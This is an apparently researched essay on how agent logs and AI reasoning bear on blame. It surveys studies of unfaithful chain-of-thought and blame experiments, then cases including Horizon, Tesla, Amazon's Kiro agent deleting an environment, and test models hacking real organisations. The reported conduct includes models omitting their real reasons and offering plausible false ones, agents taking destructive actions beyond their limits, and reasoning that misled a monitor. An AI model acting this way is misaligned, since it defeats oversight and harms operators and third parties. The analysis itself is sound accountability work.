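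Agents doing office work get much of their information from emails and files, unlike models answering multiple-choice questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the source of information affects what models disclose in their reasoning. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's preference, for example for liberal or conservative views, using the same words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. In cases where the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer when the evidence came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name their sources did not reliably fix this.

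If this also holds for the sales agent, a sentence in a buyer's email could influence its choice of attachment without appearing in its reasoning. The email should still be in the log, but an investigator would have to identify it as a possible cause without help from the agent's reasoning.

### Good reasons for opposite decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions, changing one attribute of an applicant at a time. In a test on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority ones. When the change of religion reversed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4 percent of the time.

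In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, the model rejected one and approved the other. The explanation given for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and for the approval, that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw only one of them. A bank could hand over the complete reasoning for every loan it refused, and a regulator reading the files one by one would probably not notice that applicants with the same finances had been treated differently.

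*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports similar omissions in models newer than Claude Sonnet 4, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some changes to a scenario substantially altered the models' decisions, but the models didn't mention those changes in the reasons they gave.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this kind of evidence makes written reasoning look worse than it is. In their view, an explanation that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without being false, since no short text can list everything that affected a decision. They sampled many answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of sixteen would mention the hint. For one small model and a hint from a professor, the figure was close to 90 percent. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and for other kinds of hint,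 sampling more answers made little difference. They also found that a hint could influence the answer partly through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

An omission is not a lie, and changing the model's reasoning can change what the model does. But an account that is accurate about debt and omits religion still leaves out the one thing the regulator needs to know.

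### Compared with a human witness

People can also give poor accounts of their own reasons. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between identical pairs of stockings. The position of the stockings influenced their choices, but they said they had chosen based on quality. Newer experiments, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, suggest that people can do better. Participants said how much weight they had given to each feature of the options, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. People seem to know a good deal about how they make simple choices, at least when they have no reason to lie.

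Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, came closest to questioning a model as a witness. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and added to the models' reasoning a reason to leave out an obvious name. The models usually left it out. The researchers then asked why the name was missing. When the inserted reason was mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, the three models gave it as the cause in 14, 35 and 71 percent of cases. When it expressed hatred of humans, the rates were 1, 5 and 18 percent. Otherwise the models tended to give unrelated but respectable explanations, such as wanting a mix of scientific fields. The researchers had written the inserted reasons, so the models were not exactly hiding their own motives, but an investigator who asked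 an agent to explain itself could get the same kind of answer.

An agent's later testimony deserves little weight for other reasons too. An agent that investigators question a month later may know nothing about the run except what is in the log they show it, so its answer would only be another interpretation of evidence they already have. It also has no career to protect and no fear of a perjury charge. If it says something false, that may be an ordinary mistake rather than a sign, as a human witness's lie often is, that it knew it had done something wrong.

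Investigators can rerun the same model and change one fact at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the loan applications, but they can't repeat a person's decision this way. Reruns can show what tends to influence the agent, though not for certain what influenced it in the original run.

### When a false report helps the investigator

Barez and colleagues argue that human testimony is easier to trust in important matters because others can check it against documents, while people often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. But they can check an agent's account in the same way. If the work report mentions a brochure and the log contains "prices.pdf", the contradiction shows that the executive received false information, and roughly when. Bissell could only guess what Dulles had told two presidents, but a harness can store the exact words of a report. If the firm also records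 who opens which files, an investigator can find out whether the executive read the report, and whether she looked at anything else before she told the board that the backlog was clear.

Checking an agent's account against its log works only if the log is reliable and detailed enough. The harness may have left out or invented entries. Yang and colleagues had to set aside 56 of the 395 challenged claims they first collected because the records did not establish the state of the work. In those cases, a manager could say "I was told it was done" and nobody could show from the records whether the agent had told the truth.

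A firm that keeps work reports for years but deletes logs after a month will produce many more such cases. It may have innocent reasons, since reports are small and logs are large and full of personal data. But it will still have the reports that support the executive's excuse after deleting the logs that could show she should have known better.

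## Do people blame leaders less when an algorithm or a vendor made the decision?

Suppose the firm keeps its log, and the log shows that the agent emailed the price document. Someone still has to decide how much to blame the sales executive. In Bovens's terms, the log gives the forum information, but people such as board members, voters and jurors judge her and impose consequences. If they accept "the agent did it" as an excuse, she will suffer little even if the log is accurate.

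Companies blamed algorithms before they had AI agents. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, its competitor Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". An early draft of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) opens with this story, and the paper tests whether he was right.

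### A game with real money

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) recruited 149 people at a German university for the published version of the experiment. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether a stranger's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm that made mistakes about as often as people did for the other 73. The stranger got the bonus only if one answer, picked at random from the ten, was correct.

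The stranger could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Strangers set these amounts in advance for each possible choice and outcome, without knowing which had occurred. These were the average adjustments for a wrong answer:

| Available delegate | Participant used own answers | Participant used the delegate's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| An algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

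On average, the strangers gave a reward even after a failure, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. When the answer was wrong, people who had relied on the algorithm received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than people who had answered themselves (*p* = 0.041, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time). People who had relied on another person received only 0.97 units more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the answer was correct, delegating made no significant difference to the reward, whether to the algorithm or to another person.

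Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment in a way that human delegates don't. But they tested the two groups separately and report no test of whether the gain of 4.43 is reliably larger than the gain of 0.97. A rough calculation from their figures gives a difference of 3.5 units, with a standard error of 2.7, so this difference could well be due to chance too. The experiment's strength is that the people judging had something to lose and paid out real money, but its result is only suggestive.

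### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, adds evidence that people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. It reports eight studies, most of them about a technology company that hired almost no women. Participants read that either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had rated female applicants lower.

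In one study of 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm was responsible and 73 when the specialist was. Dividing that difference by the typical spread of answers gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.42, between what researchers conventionally call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). The researchers disclose that they enlarged the sample after the first 240 people showed no significant difference. They also found the effect in five further studies, including one of about 1,500 people in the UK, where it was smaller (*d* = 0.26).

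Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged by an algorithm because they see less prejudice in it than in a person. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the difference in reactions was largest for those who said they knew most about AI.

Outrage at the company matters more to a leader than outrage at the act, but the effect on it was weaker. In a study of 458 people, participants learned how a company screened applicants before they learned that the screening was biased. Outrage at the company started at 24 for the algorithm and 11 for the specialist, since many people already disliked the use of an algorithm. It rose to 65 and 60 after they learned of the bias, and the remaining difference was not significant. In another study, 211 people judged two companies side by side. Those who read about discrimination gave the company that used the algorithm a slightly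 lower score for blame, anger and deserved punishment, 54 against 60. The Norwegian employees' support for an apology and an internal audit was about the same whether an algorithm or a person had made the decision.

The biggest effect on judgments of the company was on its legal liability. In a study of 225 men, support for holding the company liable averaged 49 when the algorithm discriminated and 67 when the specialist did (*d* = 0.61). But participants were asked about *intentional* discrimination and read that the law required proof of intent. They could reasonably doubt that an algorithm intended anything, so this result is little evidence of whether they would excuse a manager who had failed to supervise one.

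The clearest evidence that people blame leaders less for an algorithm's decisions comes from China. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, asked 1,098 citizens about mistakes by government authorities. Participants blamed the authorities less when AI had made the decision or had only assisted an official.

### A judge who follows bad advice

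Legal scholars have worried that judges will follow an algorithm's advice because it protects them from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether it does in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, the judge follows or goes against advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Before analysing the answers, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that people would blame the judge less for following the algorithm.

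The first experiment combined two samples representative of the US population, with a total of 2,765 people. Those who read that the judge had followed the algorithm blamed him *more* than those who read that he had decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale. Those who read that he had ignored its advice to imprison the driver also blamed him more, by about 6 percent of the scale. These effects were small, with *d* between 0.16 and 0.28 across the different kinds of advice, and they made no difference to whether people would vote for the judge. The algorithm's advice had about the same effect as the probation officer's.

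In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically significant. So we can't conclude that using an algorithm makes a judge look worse, but neither experiment suggests that it protects him. This may be because people thought he had neglected his job. Participants who felt he should have relied more on his own judgement blamed him more, and one comment read "they hold the office".

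Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Studies that measure only how much people blame a machine can therefore be misleading, because blaming one party more doesn't necessarily mean blaming another less. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that blaming a machine can even help investigators. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" may be a sign that an organisation gave its staff too little control. The employee in the email case could make a similar complaint about his dozens of prompts, but it would help him only if somebody then asked who had designed his job that way.

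In the second experiment, when the judge ignored the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed him about 33 percent more than people with the least. An agent's log would make it easy to find out that a manager had ignored a warning, so a manager who answers to a board that respects technical advice might be safest following the agent's advice even when it seems wrong.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about public organisations. In its preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants did not hold the organisation less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. With so many participants, the experiment could probably have detected even a fairly small drop.

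### A better excuse: the vendor

The same Dutch participants did hold a public body more responsible for discrimination by an algorithm it had developed itself than by one that came from outside. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing the technology could therefore weaken accountability.

Politicians may also receive less blame when they outsource whole services. An earlier experiment in England found no reduction in blame when a private contractor provided a service that failed. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out to a private company did reduce blame of politicians. The effect was typically weaker in the two East Asian samples.

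The two findings concern different arrangements, since a contractor that runs a service employs the staff and makes the daily decisions, while a software vendor may only supply the tool. The Dutch result is closer to the case of the leaked document, because the firm bought its agent but ran it itself. The executive would probably do better to blame the vendor than the agent. Nobody knows whether people would still accept that excuse if they learned that her own department chose which folders the agent could open.

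The vendor's reputation may also matter. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, an outside vendor had developed the hiring algorithm. Participants' outrage at the algorithm's behavior averaged 4.96 on a seven-point scale when they read that the vendor was run by women and paid men and women equally. It averaged 5.83, about the same as for a human who discriminated, when they read that the vendor was known as hostile to women. The algorithm treated the applicants identically in both versions. A firm might therefore soften the reaction to a future failure by buying from a respectable vendor, although this study measured outrage at the algorithm's behavior, not at the firm that used it.

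The type of failure could also affect how easily a firm can shift blame to its vendor. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on blame for AI systems, their developers and their users. People blamed developers and users heavily. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it was. A leaked price list is harmful but not especially unfair to anyone, so on this evidence a firm whose agent leaked one might find it harder to shift blame to the vendor than a firm with a biased hiring tool would.

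### Do managers choose machines to avoid blame?

Leaders may act as though an excuse works even when it doesn't. Ozer and colleagues describe a study by Albright (2023) of real bail decisions in Kentucky. When an algorithm recommended leniency in a borderline case, judges were about 50 percent more likely to be lenient. Albright thinks they expected to be blamed less for a bad decision if the algorithm had recommended it, though the drunk-driving experiments suggest that the public would not have excused them. The judges may also have simply found the recommendation persuasive.

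In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested the motive more directly. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that made walking aids. Each received a sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it before setting production. The researchers deliberately made the forecast poor. Managers earned slightly more if their final figure was accurate. If it was off by more than 10 percent, the board would question their competence and they would have to justify themselves in writing.

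Some managers were told they would not have to write a justification if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it proved to be. A manager who cared only about accuracy should still have corrected the forecast.

| Adviser | Average adjustment when managers could not blame the adviser | Average adjustment when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

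Managers stayed closer to a forecast they knew was bad when they could blame a human expert for it, but not when they could blame an AI, although the rules gave them the same protection in both cases. They rated the two advisers as equally competent, so a general distrust of machines doesn't easily explain the difference. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their superiors to accept a person as a scapegoat more readily than a machine. Managers who felt more comfortable dealing with the AI did stay closer to its forecast when they could blame it, adjusting the forecast by an average of 4.48 percent instead of 6.85.

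These results are tentative. Only 23 managers had a human they could blame and 33 had an AI, and the difference in how they responded just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Having to write a few lines of justification is also a much milder threat than losing a job. Still, the result matters for the employee who clicked "confirm" in the email case. If managers want a person to blame, an approval step is useful to them even when the approver can't check anything, because it puts a human name in the log.

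An experiment on promotions and dismissals found little sign that people use algorithms to escape unpleasant decisions. *Erratum: Blame the machine?* reports on 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany who imagined rating ten software engineers. Some participants' ratings would decide who was promoted, and others' would decide who was dismissed. Participants could rate the engineers themselves or delegate the task to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should delegate dismissals more often than promotions.

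Only 23 percent of participants handed the ratings over to the algorithm. The share was 4.4 percentage points higher for dismissals, but the difference was not significant. Practice rounds in which participants saw the algorithm make mistakes had a larger effect, reducing the share by 15 points. The study was a weak test of blame avoidance, however, because the employees were imaginary and nobody would hold the participants to account.

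In Feier and colleagues' game, people could have gained by delegating to an algorithm to avoid blame, but they did not clearly do so. Fifty-six percent delegated when the option was an algorithm and 46 percent when it was another person, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, as one would expect if they were trying to win the bonus for the stranger. Each person chose only once, so the game could not show whether people would learn to exploit the algorithm over time.

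### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in who judged and in what the machine did:

| Setting | Who judged | The machine's part | Did people go easier on whoever was in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle game, Germany | The person who lost the bonus | Supplied the answer | Slightly |
| Hiring, mostly US | Bystanders | Screened applicants | Slightly or not at all on outrage and blame, clearly on liability for intentional discrimination |
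| Probation, US | Bystanders | Advised the judge | No |
| Public services, Netherlands | Citizens | Discriminated | No |
| Government errors, China | Citizens | Decided or assisted | Yes |

People can be calmer about what happened without blaming the organisation less, which explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Bigman and colleagues found their most consistent effect when they asked about the discrimination itself. When they asked about outrage at the company or blame for it, they found little or no difference, as did the Dutch researchers, who asked about the organisation's responsibility. Bigman and colleagues did find a clear difference in their study of legal liability, but there the question depended on intent.

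Blame probably also depends on how much of the decision the leader handed over. The judge still made the decision himself, whereas the puzzle-solvers replaced their own answers with the algorithm's. An executive who lets an agent write and send emails is more like the puzzle-solvers, so people may blame her less. But the Chinese participants also blamed the authorities less when AI had only assisted, so how much was handed over cannot be the whole explanation.

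The findings on outrage may apply less to some kinds of harm that agents cause. An algorithm seems less guilty of discrimination because people think it lacks a prejudiced motive. But an employee who attaches the wrong file by accident has no bad motive either, so people might be no angrier with him than with an agent that did the same thing. The gap in outrage that Bigman and colleagues found might therefore shrink or disappear for the leaked document.

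It is less clear whether victims are harder to satisfy than bystanders. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but among women the difference was smaller and just short of statistical significance. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison and call for more research on it. Results from the puzzle game suggest the opposite, because the people who stood to lose money were the lenient ones. But they had lost only a small bonus to a wrong answer, and a client whose confidential prices had reached a competitor might be much less forgiving.

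That game is also the only one of these blame experiments in which judging cost anyone money. People who say in a survey that an official deserves more blame may do nothing about it. In Ozer and colleagues' first experiment, the extra blame didn't change how people said they would vote. Real stakes could therefore change the results, but one small experiment is not enough to show in which direction.

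Recent history may explain part of the Dutch result. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) studied whether officials follow an algorithm's advice selectively, and their third study found no such pattern. They suggest that a Dutch scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. It may have made ordinary citizens more alert too. If so, the excuse might work better in a country without such a scandal. Nobody has tested this by running the same experiment in China and the Netherlands.

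The American and Dutch experiments deserve the most weight because they were large and preregistered, and their questions were about the official or organisation in charge. They suggest that blaming the algorithm is a poor excuse, at least for public bodies in those two countries. There is less evidence about company executives, and the Chinese study suggests that people elsewhere may react differently.

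### What would happen if people saw the log?

None of these experiments appears to have shown participants an agent's log. The researchers described what had happened in a few sentences, which left no doubt about who gave which instruction. In practice, leaders deny responsibility partly by disputing who gave the instructions.

The nearest thing to a log is an explanation from the system itself. In the first of their studies, Lima and colleagues found that simple explanations of an AI's decision did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, such as one citing race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. They also mention an earlier study in which people blamed users *less* when a machine explained its mistake. More information therefore does not always lead people to blame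 the humans involved more, and what the record contains probably matters more than whether there is one.

A direct test could use the leaked document. Participants would act as members of the firm's board and read one of six versions of the case:

1. The agent sent the file, and there is no log.
2. The log begins with the employee's instruction and includes his click on "confirm".
3. The log also contains the executive's order to clear the backlog by Friday.
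4. The log has an hour missing around the time of the email.
5. An employee sent the file without using an agent, and there is no written record.
6. An employee sent it, and an email from the executive contains the same order.

Participants would then rate how much they blame the executive, the employee, the firm and, where there was an agent, the vendor. They would have to rate each party separately, since people may blame one more without blaming another less. They would also decide how much of the executive's bonus to withhold, because a board can be angry at an executive without imposing a penalty.

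If logs strengthen accountability, people should blame the executive more in version 3 than in version 1. If logs turn the employee into a moral crumple zone, people should blame him more and the executive less in version 2. Comparing versions 5 and 6 would show whether any written order has the same effect, with or without an agent. Version 4 would test whether people assume the worst about a gap, as many did about the eighteen and a half minutes missing from Nixon's tape. The researchers would need about 400 people per version, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2) between two versions. Slightly more people than that took part in the Dutch experiment.

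Researchers could adapt Feier and colleagues' game to test this with real money. Participants would write an instruction to an AI that solved the puzzles for them, and some of the strangers would see that instruction before deciding what to pay. A careless instruction should then cost its writer money, and a careful one might earn some back. If strangers who saw a careless instruction paid as much as strangers who saw no instruction, that would be good evidence that people can still use the machine as an excuse when their instruction is on record.

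## Who took the blame in real cases where machine records existed?

The people in those experiments judged a short story that a researcher had written. In real disputes, the facts often have to come from a machine's record, which somebody owns. Courts, a public inquiry, journalists and AI testers have all had to use such records in recent years. In each case, it matters who held the record, what it showed, who could inspect it and who took the blame.

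### The Post Office's Horizon software

Horizon is non-AI accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. The roll-out began in about September 1999, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Subpostmasters ran most branches under contract. If Horizon recorded more cash than the till contained, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*.

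Many of the missing sums had never existed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that bugs in the original software and its 2010 replacement produced "illusory" gains and losses in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this. STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* quotes Sir Wyn's conclusion that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and its own list of known errors. The Post Office could ask for the transaction records, but its contract limited how many requests it could make without paying extra, and it sometimes prosecuted without the records. Subpostmasters saw little more than what their terminals displayed. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline dozens of times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him, he defended himself without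 a lawyer, and in 2007 a High Court judge ordered him to pay about £26,000. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

The Post Office also said for years, wrongly, that nobody could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In January 2015 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues to ask for the true answer before she faced a parliamentary committee, adding "I need to say no it is not possible". Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions from their own offices. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in that case that they could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and he compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat. An entry under a subpostmaster's name therefore did not prove that the subpostmaster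 had made it.

About 550 claimants jointly brought *Bates*. Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* argues that the truth emerged only because of the huge sums behind that action. Castleton, alone in court twelve years earlier, had no realistic way to get the same records.

### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this requirement became impractical as computer evidence multiplied, and the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, reviewed it in 1997. The Post Office told the Commission that it favoured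 a change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. After the rule ended, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters without having to prove that Horizon worked.

Some such presumption is arguably sensible, because most trials now involve phone records, card payments or camera footage, and courts could not keep up if an expert had to vouch for every machine. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the burden of doing so often falls on whoever knows least about the technology. Fujitsu, for example, held the evidence of bugs that a subpostmaster needed.

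The presumption was only part of the problem, because prosecutors had a duty to disclose Horizon's faults whatever the courts presumed. The Court of Appeal relied mainly on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose when it quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. If section 69 had still been in force, the Post Office might have produced a Fujitsu witness to say that the computer was working properly. But the Post Office would at least have had to do this in each case, and a defence lawyer could have asked how the witness knew.

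In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked lawyers and others whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. It said a change could put more onus on whoever supplies the digital evidence. By September 2026 that government had left office, and the official website still listed the consultation as closed, with no outcome. The presumption therefore appears to stand, and it could apply to an AI agent's log just as it could to a till's records.

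### Blame after Horizon

Subpostmasters took the blame for about two decades, and the inquiry linked 13 suicides to the scandal. Managers have since mostly offered an old excuse, that nobody told them. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court, had not disclosed bugs he knew about. Jenkins has said that nobody properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. According to a closing statement at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in December 2024, the Post Office's lawyers never passed Clarke's advice to the board, because of "collective failure", not by design. Vennells told the inquiry that she had been too trusting.

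Clarke wrote a second advice that summer, after hearing that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of a weekly call about Horizon's problems. Courts had convicted the subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon's records, and people at the Post Office were apparently worried that their own records could be used against them.

In *We apologise unreservedly*, Post Office chair Nigel Railton said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". That is true, but it spreads responsibility across many people, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. The Post Office Project, a blog that follows the inquiry, notes that the law forbids Sir Wyn to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. The first volume of his final report covers the human cost and compensation. A later volume will address Fujitsu's share of the blame, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office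 scandal bring in 2026*, which also reports that the police are investigating the company and that Castleton is suing it. In surveys, the involvement of an outside supplier can reduce the blame people place on a public body, but here the Post Office itself had brought the prosecutions.

### Tesla's missing crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee had dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

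The car recorded the crash, sent the recording to Tesla's servers within about three minutes, and then deleted its own copy, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which drew on the trial transcripts. Tesla then had the only full version but repeatedly denied having it. A forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found traces of the upload that had survived the deletion, much as the backup tapes had preserved what Poindexter and North deleted.

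Tesla said it had mistakenly believed the data wasn't there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Electrek calls the episode a cover-up. Tesla's denials all favoured the company, although a large company can lose track of a file. A plaintiff without an expert would have had to accept the denials.

There was evidence against both Tesla and McGee. Electrek reports that the car's map data marked the area as one where Autopilot's steering should be restricted, yet Autopilot stayed on and no alarm sounded for McGee to take over. Tesla said McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. McGee admitted he had been distracted.

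In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee and one-third to Tesla (Straight Arrow News, *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). Compensation came to $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

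Nobody outside the jury knows how much the missing data mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jurors accepted two claims about Autopilot's design: that Tesla should have restricted it to suitable roads, and that it monitored drivers' attention poorly. Both claims would hold even if Tesla had handed over everything at the start. The punitive award is harder to explain without the missing data, because punitive damages punish conduct and the jurors had heard that Tesla deleted evidence. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) notes that Tesla had put the full blame on drivers in earlier cases.

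### Amazon and the agent that deleted an environment

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending failed in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) first reported the failure in February. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

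Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a comment in which the company said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An agent can delete an environment only if it chooses to and has permission. The newspaper's sources described the choice, and Amazon described the permission. If both accounts are accurate, the choice and the permission both helped cause the outage, and "user error, not AI" is a decision about which to call the cause.

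Amazon's explanation also leaves open who the user was. Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The engineer using Kiro may not have been the person who set those permissions. If Kiro acted through the engineer's account, the logs of the systems it changed might list the engineer as the person who deleted the environment.

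Management had a part in this too. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* quotes a senior employee who said that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon sells Kiro as well as using it, and a company in that position loses less business by blaming an employee's settings than by blaming its product.

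Publishing the log would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but Amazon's rebuttal didn't include it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that Amazon also wrote an internal report on the outage and never shared it publicly, so outsiders can't even tell how many outages there were. Several employees told the Financial Times about a second one, involving another Amazon coding tool, while Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon may have good reasons to keep the log private, since it would describe the inner workings of a system that customers depend on. The outage was also minor, and Amazon says that no customer contacted it about it. But without the log, readers have to choose between the accounts of unnamed employees and Amazon's account of its own conduct.

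A few weeks later Amazon issued another correction, about outages on its shopping website. It again blamed user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. This divided the fault more fairly, because it included whoever built the systems.

### Security tests that reached real targets

The best examples of agent logs in use come from tests of AI models' hacking skills, in which a model tries to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The transcripts contain the model's tool calls, their results and its written reasoning.

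In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts, quite possibly nobody would have linked these intrusions to an AI model.

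The transcripts had been available for months, but Anthropic searched them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. That search missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which came to light in August when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Logs can support accountability only if somebody reads them, and at that scale the first reader is usually another AI model.

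Anthropic also changed its mind about who was at fault. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably the models act as intended). The models' reasoning included statements that they were in a simulation, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described work on both security and alignment. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

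In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. To test the model's excuse, researchers showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but hardly changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that the internet was real did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

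The model's written reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts after a run and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

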